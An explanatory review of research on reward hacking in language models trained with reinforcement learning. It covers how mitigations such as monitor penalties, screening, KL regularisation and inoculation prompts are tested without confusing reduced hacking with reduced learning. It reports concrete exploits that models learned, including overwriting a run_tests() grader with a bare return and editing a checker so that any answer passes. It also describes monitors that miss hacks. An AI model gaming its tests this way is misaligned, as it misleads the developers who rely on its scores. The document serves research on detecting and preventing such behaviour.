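# Evaluating reward hacking mitigations at matched task capability

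## Reward hacking and how mitigations are tested

Reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming, occurs when a machine-learning model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, without doing the task its developers intended. For example, a coding model may delete a test that its program fails, or a chat model may agree with a mistaken user because the grader rewards agreement. A mitigation is any change to the training, environment, prompt or model that aims to reduce such behaviour. Papers that propose a mitigation usually show that hacking became rarer, but this result is hard to interpret because hacking can also become rarer when the model learns less.

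### The training loop

In each round of reinforcement learning, a language model receives a task and produces several attempts at it. A program or a second model scores each attempt. An update to the first model's parameters then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The model isn't given a correct answer, so it learns about the task only through the scores.

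Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran this loop on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each of the 400 training steps used 16 problems, with 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing every unit test (a short check of the program's output on a known input), so a correct solution scored 3.5 and a program that compiled but failed a test scored 0.5.

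The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same problem. The standard formula, which Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, also take as their starting point, gives attempt $i$ an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

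$r_i$ is the attempt's reward, the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 3 of the 16 attempts are correct and the other 13 compile but fail. This is close to the 20% success rate that Wong and colleagues report for the untrained model on these problems. The mean reward is about 1.06, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.1, and each failure gets about −0.5. On a harder problem that no attempt solves, a single attempt that passes by tampering with the tests gets an advantage of about +3.9, and it is the only attempt that the update makes more likely. If no attempt had tampered, all 16 rewards would have been equal and every advantage zero, so the model would have learned nothing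 from the reward on that problem.

### Proxy reward and true reward

In the LeetCode environment, a model can tamper with the grading by defining its own `run_tests()` function, which replaces the grader's function of the same name. If the model's version contains only a `return` statement, any solution passes. The prompt mentions that `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not that the model can replace it.

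The proxy reward is the score used in training, which here is 3.0 for any code that passes whichever version of `run_tests()` is in place. The true reward is the score that would reflect what the developer wants, which is code that passes the original tests. The two rewards agree on every attempt that doesn't change `run_tests()`.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same team on the same environment, sorts attempts by whether the code passes the original tests, whether it defines its own `run_tests()`, and whether it passes that version. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes its own version and fails the original. Code that overwrites the function but also solves the problem goes into a separate category. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack on 0.09% of attempts. With the loophole open, it found the exploit within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the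 trained models hacked on about 79% of test attempts. On another 14%, they overwrote the tests but also gave a correct answer. Some of the replacement functions printed the test results without checking them, and others checked only the worked examples from the problem statement.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They describe reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal condition concerns a pair of reward functions and a set of policies. A policy $\pi$ is a way of behaving (here, a trained model), and $J(\pi)$ is the reward it earns on average. The pair is "hackable" if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

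$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ is the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the reward used in training but lowers the true reward. In the coding case, $\pi$ could be a model that solves a quarter of the problems without tampering with the tests, and $\pi'$ could be one that overwrites the tests every time and actually solves a tenth.

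Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. But they prove that over the full set of policies, including those that act partly at random, a reversal always exists unless one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically. They acknowledge that this standard is strict, because a proxy fails it if any reversal exists, even one that training is unlikely to find.

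In experiments, "reward hacking" usually refers to the behaviour rather than to the pair of rewards. The formula is still a useful check on what an experiment measures. Its two quantities are proxy reward and true reward, and a count of exploits is neither.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks where the scoring rule itself favours the wrong behaviour from hacks where the rule is reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Preventing the first kind requires rewriting the scoring rule, and preventing the second requires fixing the environment. Overwriting `run_tests()` is an example of the second kind. So is a common exploit in repository tasks, where a model must repair a bug in a real software project. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how a badly prepared copy of a project can still contain its later history, including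 the official fix, which the model can then look up. The medical chat environment that Wong and colleagues built is an example of the first kind, because its scoring rule gives 1.0 for an answer that matches a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's own suggestion.

### Families of mitigation

Many mitigations rely on a classifier, rule or model, called a monitor, to flag suspected hacks during training. The monitor may be a language model instructed to judge each attempt, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being trained.

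A reward penalty lowers the reward for suspicious attempts. In *HACKTRACE*, for example, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) train on $R - \lambda\psi$, where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $\psi$ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily suspicion counts. Screening drops flagged attempts from the update. A large enough penalty pushes the model away from the flagged behaviour, whereas screening only withholds reinforcement. Both methods are affected by the monitor's mistakes, so when it flags honest code, a penalty discourages good work and screening discards it.

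Regularisation toward the starting model needs no monitor. It penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Since the starting model in these experiments almost never hacks, staying close to it makes hacking harder to learn, but the same penalty applies to anything else the model might learn. Newer variants restrict where the penalty applies. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, apply it only to the model's behaviour under its default prompt, while training uses a different one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies it to the words of the prompt, not to the response.

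In inoculation prompting, developers add text to the training prompt that encourages the exploit or describes it outright, then remove that text after training. They hope the model will tie hacking to the instruction and behave normally without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a prompt that specified exactly which function to override. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites risk reports in which Anthropic says it trained two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly this way. Developers expect hacking during training under this method, so only tests without the added text can show whether it worked.

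Other methods edit the model's parameters or activations. Ward and colleagues add two sets of new neurons and let attempts flagged by a monitor update only one set, which they delete after training. The flags determine which neurons are updated but don't change the reward, so the model gains no reward by evading the monitor. They compare this with preventative steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations during training and removes it at test time. The vector is the average difference between the activations on hacking and non-hacking attempts.

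The most direct approach is to close the loophole in the environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports removing project histories that exposed fixes, and restoring protected test files so that a model's edits to them could not affect its score. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes running a dedicated "hack agent" in the training environments until it could find no more exploits. This can take a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing its environments before training began and still merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, though some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than exploits. Other methods are needed mainly because developers cannot be sure of closing every loophole in advance.

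### The usual experiment

Researchers test a mitigation by training the same starting model with and without it in an environment with a known loophole. The model trained without it is the unmitigated baseline. A careful study also includes a clean baseline, a model trained the same way in an environment without the loophole, to show what the model would have learned with nothing to exploit. The researchers then give every model new problems with the loophole open and measure the hack rate, which is the share of attempts that exploit the loophole. Wong and colleagues rename the evaluation function at this stage to make sure that the model has not just memorised the habit of writing a function called `run_tests()`.

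A single training run is weak evidence, because runs that differ only in their random seed, which mainly determines the order of the problems, can end far apart. *Steering RL Training* used three runs per method in its monitor experiments, and in most of them either the mitigation suppressed hacking completely or hacking broke out and reached 40–60%. Because an average over such runs may not describe any of them, Wong and colleagues, who used ten seeds per method, often report the share of runs in which hacking took hold. For most purposes, they define this as more hacks than correct answers during training. This share differs from the hack rate, although the two are easy to confuse.

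The headline result is then a comparison of hack rates with and without the mitigation. Qwen3-4B hacks on well under 1% of attempts before training, so skipping training altogether would give a nearly perfect result. A method that keeps the model close to its starting point can get a good hack rate for much the same reason.

Zhao and colleagues ran into this in the same LeetCode setting. Ordinary KL regularisation reduced hacking to 0.0% under every prompt they tried and left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model. Their restricted version reduced hacking to 0.2% or less, with accuracy close to that of unmitigated training. Accuracy varied by up to about four points between runs, so the exact gap between the two methods is uncertain. A reader who saw only the hack rates would have no reason to prefer either method, because any difference between them shows up only in accuracy.

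Wong and colleagues also saw runs "degenerate" under some strong penalties until the model returned only incorrect answers. They count these runs as failures, alongside the runs that hacked, whereas a simple count of hacks would score them as successes.

A low hack rate can therefore come from a model that has learned to solve the problems without using the loophole, or from one that has learned very little and has not learned the exploit either. Readers can't tell from the hack rate alone which model was trained, so researchers have to report something else alongside it.

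## How a mitigation can lower the hack rate by impairing learning

### Taking the hack rate apart

A model's hack rate depends partly on how many of the tasks it could have done honestly. Let $p$ be the chance that the model can solve a task without the exploit, $q$ the chance that it hacks when it can't solve the task, and $r$ the chance that it hacks when it can. The hack rate is then

$$H = (1-p)\,q + p\,r.$$

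Suppose a model hacks on half of the problems it can't solve and on none of those it can, so $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0$. If it can solve 20% of the problems, its hack rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If it later learns to solve 60%, the rate halves to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though the model still hacks on half of the problems it can't solve.

This effect is large only if the model hacks mainly when it is stuck, that is, if $q$ is well above $r$. Models not trained on the loophole do seem to behave this way. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted solution files and exploitable bugs in text games, then made the games harder in steps, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most of the five models and three games, though each combination had only ten trials. *Breaking Bad* (2026) found that, during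 coding tasks, a signal inside the model that the task was going badly rose before a hack, although one of its tests included only five hacking runs. On the coding benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), hacking generally fell as models solved more problems. The paper leaves open whether hacking has only moved to harder tasks, which the formula predicts if $q$ stays fixed.

Training on a loophole can also raise $r$. The unmitigated LeetCode models often overwrote the tests even when their answer was correct. Once $r$ equals $q$, the hack rate is $q$ regardless of $p$.

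Wong and colleagues don't count those correct answers as hacks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the same loophole but counts such answers as hacks if the model's test function is harmful, for instance because it would accept a trivial placeholder solution. Values of $r$ from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

### Willingness and skill

A mitigation that only lowered $p$ would raise the hack rate, from 0.20 to 0.40 in the example above. Impaired learning lowers the hack rate because a model also has to learn how to hack. We can write $q = w \times s$, where $w$ is the model's willingness (the chance that it uses an exploit if it has one) and $s$ is its skill (the chance that it finds an exploit and carries it out).

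The invented numbers below compare an unmitigated model with two mitigated ones, again with $r = 0$.

| Model | Can solve ($p$) | Willingness ($w$) | Skill ($s$) | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.200 |
| Mitigated, less willing to hack | 0.60 | 0.256 | 0.625 | 0.064 |
| Mitigated, learned less | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.064 |

Both mitigations cut the hack rate by about two thirds. One made the model less willing to hack, while the other left it just as willing but bad at both hacking and the task.

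Experiments can vary skill and willingness separately, at least roughly. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer file at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file deep in a crowded directory tree, and hack rates fell at each step. Two of the five models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every trial when the prompt gave the location and in none at any higher level. The next level required only listing the home directory, which both models can do, so the drop probably reflects a failure to look, and skill in this sense includes happening to find the exploit.

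EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found the reverse pattern, in which models became more capable of hacking without becoming more likely to hack unprompted. EleutherAI trained models on some of 26 types of coding exploit and tested them on others. Models from the Qwen family got better at the new exploits only when the prompt included an explicit request to hack. Without that request, they were also very slow to learn to hack during reinforcement learning.

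A partial remedy is to count hacks only among attempts that earn the reward. *Countdown-Code* does this on ordinary coding problems by considering only solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear never to hack. If every hack in the table above earns the reward, hacks make up 25% of rewarded attempts for the unmitigated model, 10% for the model less willing to hack, and 24% for the one that learned less. The third model then looks almost as bad as the first, which seems right. But this measure also drops to zero if a model completely loses the ability to hack, so it doesn't replace a separate measurement of capability.

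### How mitigations get in the way of learning

The easiest way to get a low hack rate is to stop training before the model finds the exploit. Exploits are rare at first. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to hack on 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one attempted hack about 1.4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 5.6% of the time.

Deng and colleagues studied this timing in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Onset varied with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems, and also between repeats of the same set-up. A mitigation that slows the updates could therefore delay onset until after the last training step and produce a hack rate near zero without making the model less inclined to hack.

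Delaying hacking doesn't always reduce capability, though. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose problem orders that would postpone hacking. In real training, these orders delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders, and accuracy measured before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

Training for longer directly tests whether a mitigation has only delayed hacking. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their training problems with easier ones and found that hacking took hold in 60% of unmonitored runs, down from 100%, and started about 70 steps later on average. They then doubled the length of the easy-problem runs from 400 to 800 steps. Hack rates and accuracy barely changed, so delay doesn't explain the drop to 60%. They did not extend their other runs because of the cost.

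Penalties impair learning when the monitor flags honest work. In the LeetCode environment, the standard penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, so a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags scores 0.5, the same as an unflagged program that compiles and fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, gives a formula for random errors. If a grader rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

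$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

For example, with an otherwise perfect grader, a penalty that cancels the reward on 30% of correct attempts leaves 70% of the signal. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), this kind of noise mostly slows training without changing where it ends up, as long as $J$ is above zero. If $J$ is zero or negative, more training doesn't help.

Systematic grading errors can also delay learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that trained models on arithmetic problems with a deliberately corrupted grader. When the grader rejected correct answers written in one common format, the models first dropped the format and then reached about the same final accuracy as with a correct grader. A model wrongly penalized by a mitigation may recover in the same way, but if the experiment stops too early, the temporary shortfall will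 look like lost capability.

Screening can discard honest attempts rather than penalizing them. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, and a monitor drops each attempt with a probability of one half. The chance of losing all three correct attempts is one in eight. If the remaining attempts all compile and fail, they have equal rewards, so the model gets no learning signal from them. If only one attempt is correct, the chance of losing it is one in two, so the loss is greatest on the hardest problems. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening reduces the effective batch size in this way. They also keep the KL penalty on dropped attempts, so the pull toward the starting model stays the same while the reward signal weakens.

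That pull alone can stop most learning, as ordinary KL regularisation did in the runs by Zhao and colleagues. According to *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), this is hard to avoid when good behaviour lies far from the starting point, because a penalty strong enough to suppress hacking also suppresses the improvement. In its experiments, which used ten seeds and two measures of distance, there was often no penalty strength that suppressed hacking but allowed the improvement.

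Some of this impairment may be specific to KL regularisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares KL regularisation with a method that penalises large gradients. On a small chat model, the gradient method reached a higher win rate (how often a judge preferred the model's answers) in less time on all three seeds, though the win rate margins were only 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

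The most extreme outcome is collapse into useless output, which Wong and colleagues saw in 12 of their 670 training runs. It typically starts when the monitor penalises most attempts in a group. If a few worthless answers escape the monitor, they score higher than the honest failures it flags, so training favours them. In one run, the monitor penalised the model steadily for about 250 steps, though almost none of the attempts it flagged were hacks. Correctness and the penalty then both fell to zero, and the model earned only the 0.5 reward for code that compiles. Collapsed models produced blank space, garbled text, programs that printed "Hello, world!" or functions that returned their input unchanged.

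Collapse was rare overall but common under the harshest settings. When the penalty grew in proportion to the monitor's score, up to twice the reward for correctness, 40% of runs collapsed. Two of the 12 collapses were instead caused by a reward that gave partial credit for each test passed, and one of these happened in an environment with no loophole. So a run can collapse for reasons other than the mitigation.

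Training curves can help distinguish these problems. In the table below, honest accuracy is the share of attempts that pass the original tests. Training reward can't replace this measure because hacks also raise the reward. The last row describes what Wong and colleagues observed, and the other rows are expectations based on the mechanisms above.

| Problem | Hack rate during training | Honest accuracy | Other signs |
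|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed discovery | Near zero, but may rise if training continues | Still rising at the last step | The run looks like the early part of an unmitigated run |
| Penalties on honest work | Low | Rises more slowly than in the clean baseline | The monitor flags many more attempts than are hacks |
| Heavy screening | Low | Rises slowly and unevenly | Few attempts remain in each group, and many groups have equal rewards |
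| Staying close to the starting model | Near zero | Levels off near its starting value | KL divergence stays small, and longer training doesn't help |
| Collapse | Near zero | Drops abruptly to zero | The penalty also drops to zero, and the answers are visibly worthless |

### The Countdown-Code experiment

*Countdown-Code* gives an example of mitigations that produce similar hack rates but very different capability. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine the given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. The model receives two files, one with the puzzle and one with the code that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore cheat by making the checker accept any answer or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

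The proxy reward depends on the returned checker, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle, which a program can verify exactly. An attempt that earns only the proxy reward is a hack.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went into reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the checker. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without any instruction to cheat, sometimes after failing to find a solution. After this fine-tuning, several models that had not hacked before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the highest rate, hacking on 96% of test problems.

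The mitigation experiment used this model and tried four approaches:

- Defensive prompts told the model not to modify the checker. There was a mild version and a stricter one, which warned that any trick would invalidate the solution.
- Reward penalties reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25.
- Inoculation prompting used a training prompt that described the loophole.
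- Data cleaning removed the hacks from the fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning began.

| Mitigation | Hack rate | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Milder prompt | Below 20% | Settles near 0.40 |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Drops early, then partly recovers |
| Reward penalties | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Cleaned fine-tuning data | Near zero | Reaches about 0.78 |

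The prompts suppressed hacking faster than the penalties did, so they would look better in a comparison of hack rates alone. But under the stricter prompt, the model ended up solving nothing. It hacked on fewer than 20% of attempts, so more than 80% earned neither reward. It's not clear why an instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately had this effect.

The penalties probably did little harm because they were rarely, if ever, applied to honest work. A hack in this environment requires editing a file, so comparing the files before and after can detect it much more reliably than real monitors can detect hacks.

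It is more surprising that the penalties worked at all, because even the largest left a hack with a reward of 0.25, above the zero for a failure. If a group contains only hacks and failures, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the size of the penalty, and the update reinforces the hacks as strongly as it would without one (leaving aside a small reward for formatting). This kind of penalty can discourage hacking only in groups that also contain honest solutions, so it works only if the model can solve some problems honestly.

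Data cleaning had the best results on both measures, but it isn't directly comparable to the other methods. It prevented the model from learning to hack, whereas the others started from a model that had already been exposed to the hacks. It also requires a way to check the true answer for every fine-tuning example, though only once.

The researchers also tested whether the effect of the penalties carried over to ordinary programming problems. They showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest, and another language model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had hard-coded the answers. As the penalty increased, the share of passing solutions judged to be hard-coded fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The HumanEval rate was only 3% before any of this training, so the penalty reduced hacking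 but didn't return it to its original level. These results don't show how many problems the penalised models could solve.

### When hacking displaces honest learning

A mitigation can also raise capability, because hacking interferes with learning the task. In *Countdown-Code*, when hacking increased sharply, the true reward stopped rising in two models and fell in two others. Once nearly every attempt in a group earns full reward through the exploit, an honest solution has no advantage over a hack, so training no longer favors improving at the task or even retaining existing ability.

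The damage depends on the exploit. Egashira and colleagues made their grader accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the word was "python", the models started writing code followed by made-up output instead of the reasoning that solved the problems, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

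Blocking an exploit can both reduce hacking and improve task accuracy. When Wong and colleagues replaced the Qwen3 235B monitor with GLM 5.1, a more capable model, there was less hacking, and accuracy after training was 19.4% instead of 12.7%.

A model also has less to gain from hacking when it can solve more problems honestly. Wong and colleagues estimate that, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming the model solves 35% of problems. By the same arithmetic, the two rewards are equal at a solve rate of 20%, which is about where the untrained model starts. A mitigation that impairs learning to solve problems honestly early in training could therefore make hacking more attractive.

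The change in capability after a mitigation combines these opposing effects. One way to separate them is to apply the same mitigation in an environment without the loophole, where there is no hacking to prevent, so any loss in capability must come from the mitigation. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested several methods this way on coding problems and found no differences in accuracy beyond what chance would explain.

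The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If hacking has ruined the unmitigated model, even a harmful mitigation can look good next to it. In *Countdown-Code*, the unmitigated model hacked on 96% of test problems, so it solved at most about 4% honestly. The milder defensive prompt raised the true reward to about 0.40, which is about ten times that maximum but only about half of the 0.78 the same model reached with cleaned data.

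## Measuring hacking and task capability separately

Measuring hacking and task capability separately requires two tests, one in which the exploit works and one in which it doesn't. *Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 post on the LeetCode environment, applies this design to penalties and screening with five monitors, and to several inoculation prompts. It covers one small model and mainly one exploit, so its results may not carry over to other settings, but it illustrates well what each part of the design is for.

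### Sorting the answers

The team wanted to study hacking that a model learns during training, without a prompt that encourages it. They avoided set-ups that put a wrong test or misleading hint in the prompt, because a model that goes along with either might simply be following instructions.

The model never sees the full set of LeetCode tests. Wong and colleagues, in their later paper on the same environment, use those tests and any test function in the answer to sort attempts under five labels:

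| Label | Passes the original tests | Defines its own test function | Passes its own function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | – |
| Correct with an attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed hack | Usually no | Yes | No |
| Wrong | No | No | – |

Correct answers, correct answers with an attempted hack, and hacks all earn the full 3.5 points in training, so they can't be told apart by their reward. Only answers labelled "hack" count towards the hack rate. In a failed hack, the model writes tests that its own code can't pass.

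The team chose this exploit because the untrained model almost never used it and because it didn't require giving away information about the problem. It also avoids a labelling difficulty found in two other versions. In those, the prompt included a test function and asked the model to return it with the solution. The model sometimes left the function out, and the team couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or tampering. The prompt in the chosen version contains no test function, so the model must have added any that appears in its answer.

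The model might still have misunderstood what the function was for, so the team tried two other wordings, with one training run each. In the first, they explained that the function checks the code and raises an error if a test fails. In the second, they stated outright that writing a function with that name would overwrite the real one. The model learned to hack with both wordings. The hack rate with the first was only about 21%, compared with the usual 79%, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the explanation caused the drop.

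### One test with the loophole open and one with it closed

The test set has 113 problems, and each model attempts every problem ten times. The team measures the hack rate with the loophole open. They measure task capability with it closed, by counting the answers that pass the original tests.

Counting hacks and correct answers with the loophole open isn't enough to measure task capability, because a model may hack a problem that it could have solved. In the coding environment, hacking can therefore lower the number of answers that pass the original tests, though it can't raise it. The unmitigated models hacked on about 79% of attempts, so they can't have solved more than about 21% with the loophole open. If a mitigation raised the share of problems solved, the model might have become better at programming, or it might only have stopped hacking problems it could already solve. Closing the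 loophole rules out the second explanation because the model can no longer hack in either case.

In other environments, an open loophole can inflate measured capability. In the medical chat environment, half of the patients' suggestions are correct, so a model that agreed with every patient would be right about half the time without knowing any medicine. Wong and colleagues therefore measure capability on questions without suggestions.

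A loophole-closed test can still underestimate the skill of a model that keeps trying an exploit that no longer works. The LeetCode version reduces this risk by leaving out the sentence that names the test function, so nothing in the prompt suggests writing one. A low score from such a model may still be informative, since a developer who deploys it gets the same useless answers, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the underlying skill.

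Habits can also distort the hack-rate test, so the team renames the test function. The prompt uses one of ten other names, such as `verify_answer`, and only a function with that name overwrites the grader's. Writing `run_tests()` out of habit therefore has no effect on the grader. Renaming the function also reveals whether a mitigation has only taught the model to avoid the name `run_tests()`, which would look like complete success if the test kept that name.

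### Three reference models

Neither score means much on its own, so the team compares every mitigated model with three others.

The first is the model before training. It hacked or tried to hack on 0.09% of attempts, so the hacking was not there from the start. It also solved about 12% of the test problems. A mitigated model that still solves about 12% has learned little or nothing useful, however rarely it hacks.

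The clean baseline shows how much the model could have learned. It also rules out programming practice alone as a cause of hacking, because the baseline's hack rate was about 0% when the team tested it with the loophole open.

The unmitigated baseline shows that the model would have learned to hack without a mitigation, which can't be taken for granted. EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking through reinforcement learning alone in two larger Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and failed. Any mitigation tested in those runs would have looked effective, because the hack rate would have been near zero without it.

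The team counts a mitigation as successful if its hack rate isn't significantly higher than the clean baseline's and its capability isn't significantly lower. This standard is harder to meet than beating the unmitigated baseline, which may have lost much of its ability to solve problems. Late in some unmitigated training runs, the model gave fewer correct answers that also attempted a hack, and instead produced hacks without a correct answer. The team describes this as the model unlearning how to answer correctly.

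### Results for penalties and screening

The team trained each model for 200 steps and ran each method three times. A run took about three hours on four high-end GPUs, and runs that needed a probe cost about $60. Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a funding request for the project's computing, lists a total cost of $7,909. More runs would have made the results much more reliable but raised the cost proportionally.

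The monitors differed in how they identified hacks:

- The exact monitor used the true labels from the hidden tests. Developers wouldn't normally have these, so it shows what a perfect monitor could achieve.
- Two simulated monitors started from the true labels and flipped some of them at random, to give 90% and 70% accuracy.
- The team trained the probe on answers from models that had already learned to hack.
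- The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, with a prompt that described common ways of cheating.

The penalty was 3.0 points, the same as the reward for a correct answer. In the table below, a run "hacked" if hacks outnumbered correct answers at some point during training.

| Monitor | Hacking with penalty | Hacking with screening | Task capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | About 0% | 0.9% | Above the clean baseline with both methods |
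| Simulated, 90% and 70% accurate | 15% on average at 90%, where one of three runs hacked | More than with penalties overall | Lower than with the exact monitor, with a larger loss under penalties |
| Probe, about 80% accurate during penalty training | 0%, and no run hacked | One of three runs hacked | Higher than with the judge |
| Judge, about 50% accurate during training | Largely suppressed | Two of three runs hacked | Well below the exact monitor and the probe |

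The judge's results show most clearly why both measures are needed. It caught about 85–95% of hacks, but its overall accuracy was only about 50%, so it must also have flagged a lot of honest work. When used as a penalty, it largely prevented hacking, but the models trained with it were much worse at programming. Someone who looked only at the hack rate might have rated it close to the exact monitor.

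The same pattern held across all the monitors. More accurate monitors produced more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. Monitor accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with the final hack rate. In this experiment, then, a poor monitor mainly reduced capability.

Four screening runs ended with hack rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run. But at equal monitor accuracy, screening left capability about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalties did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points). The better method therefore depends on how much hacking a developer would accept for that gain in capability.

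Some hacking remained even though screening with an exact monitor dropped every hack before the update, possibly because of how the team defined a hack. A correct answer that also overwrites the tests doesn't count as one, so it stays in the batch and earns full reward. Screening therefore keeps rewarding the habit of overwriting tests, and the team saw attempted hacks increase while it was removing the successful ones. A penalty, by contrast, pushes the model away from hacks whenever the group also contains a correct answer.

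The one penalty run that ended above 20% used the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. The three runs with that monitor averaged 15% hacking, which is roughly what one run at 45% and two near zero would give. The team traced the failure to the size of the penalty. When the monitor catches a hack, the hack earns 0.5, and when it misses one, the hack earns 3.5. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

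which is more than the 0.5 that an unflagged wrong answer earns. So on problems the model can't solve, hacking still pays. The team calculates that a penalty of 4.0 would bring the average down to −0.10. But a correct answer that the monitor wrongly flagged would then score −0.5, a full point below an unflagged wrong answer. A larger penalty might well reduce hacking at the expense of capability, and only the loophole-closed test would reveal that.

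Surprisingly, the probe allowed no hacking when used as a penalty, although it was less accurate during training than the simulated monitor that allowed hacking in one run. The team suggests that the probe may detect something that comes before a hack. That is possible, but the difference is only one run in three.

### Results for inoculation prompting

The inoculation prompts ranged from stating that passing the tests was the model's only objective to fully describing the loophole. The team removed these prompts before testing. In one run, the model never learned to hack during training, so a low hack rate afterwards would be weak evidence about the prompt's effect.

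Once the prompt was removed, hack rates ranged from low in some runs to almost every problem in others. The prompt that protected best against hacking combined the instruction to pass the tests with the description of the loophole, but it also reduced capability the most. Judged by hack rates alone, it would have looked like the best choice. It is also less useful in practice, because a developer who can describe a loophole this precisely could often close it instead.

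### Why some mitigated models beat the clean baseline

With the exact monitor, both penalties and screening produced models that solved more problems than the clean baseline, which the team had expected to be about the best result possible. They offer two tentative explanations. The model may do something like attempted hacking even when no loophole exists, such as defining useless test functions under other names, and the mitigations may discourage this. Or hacking may go together with careless reasoning, so that discouraging one discourages the other.

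Neither explanation fits the penalty results very well. With an exact monitor, a hack earns 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5, the same as any other program that compiles but fails. A correct answer earns 3.5 whether or not it overwrites the tests. These are almost exactly the rewards in the clean environment. (The exception is that a correct program loses its reward if it fails the model's own faulty tests, which can happen only when the loophole is open.) Compared with clean training, the penalty therefore gives the model hardly any extra reason to avoid useless functions or careless reasoning.

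The prompts in the loophole environment still contain an extra sentence naming the test function, which may change how the model writes its code. Results also vary by chance between runs. A clean baseline with the same sentence in its prompt and the exploit disabled would separate the effect of the sentence from chance variation.

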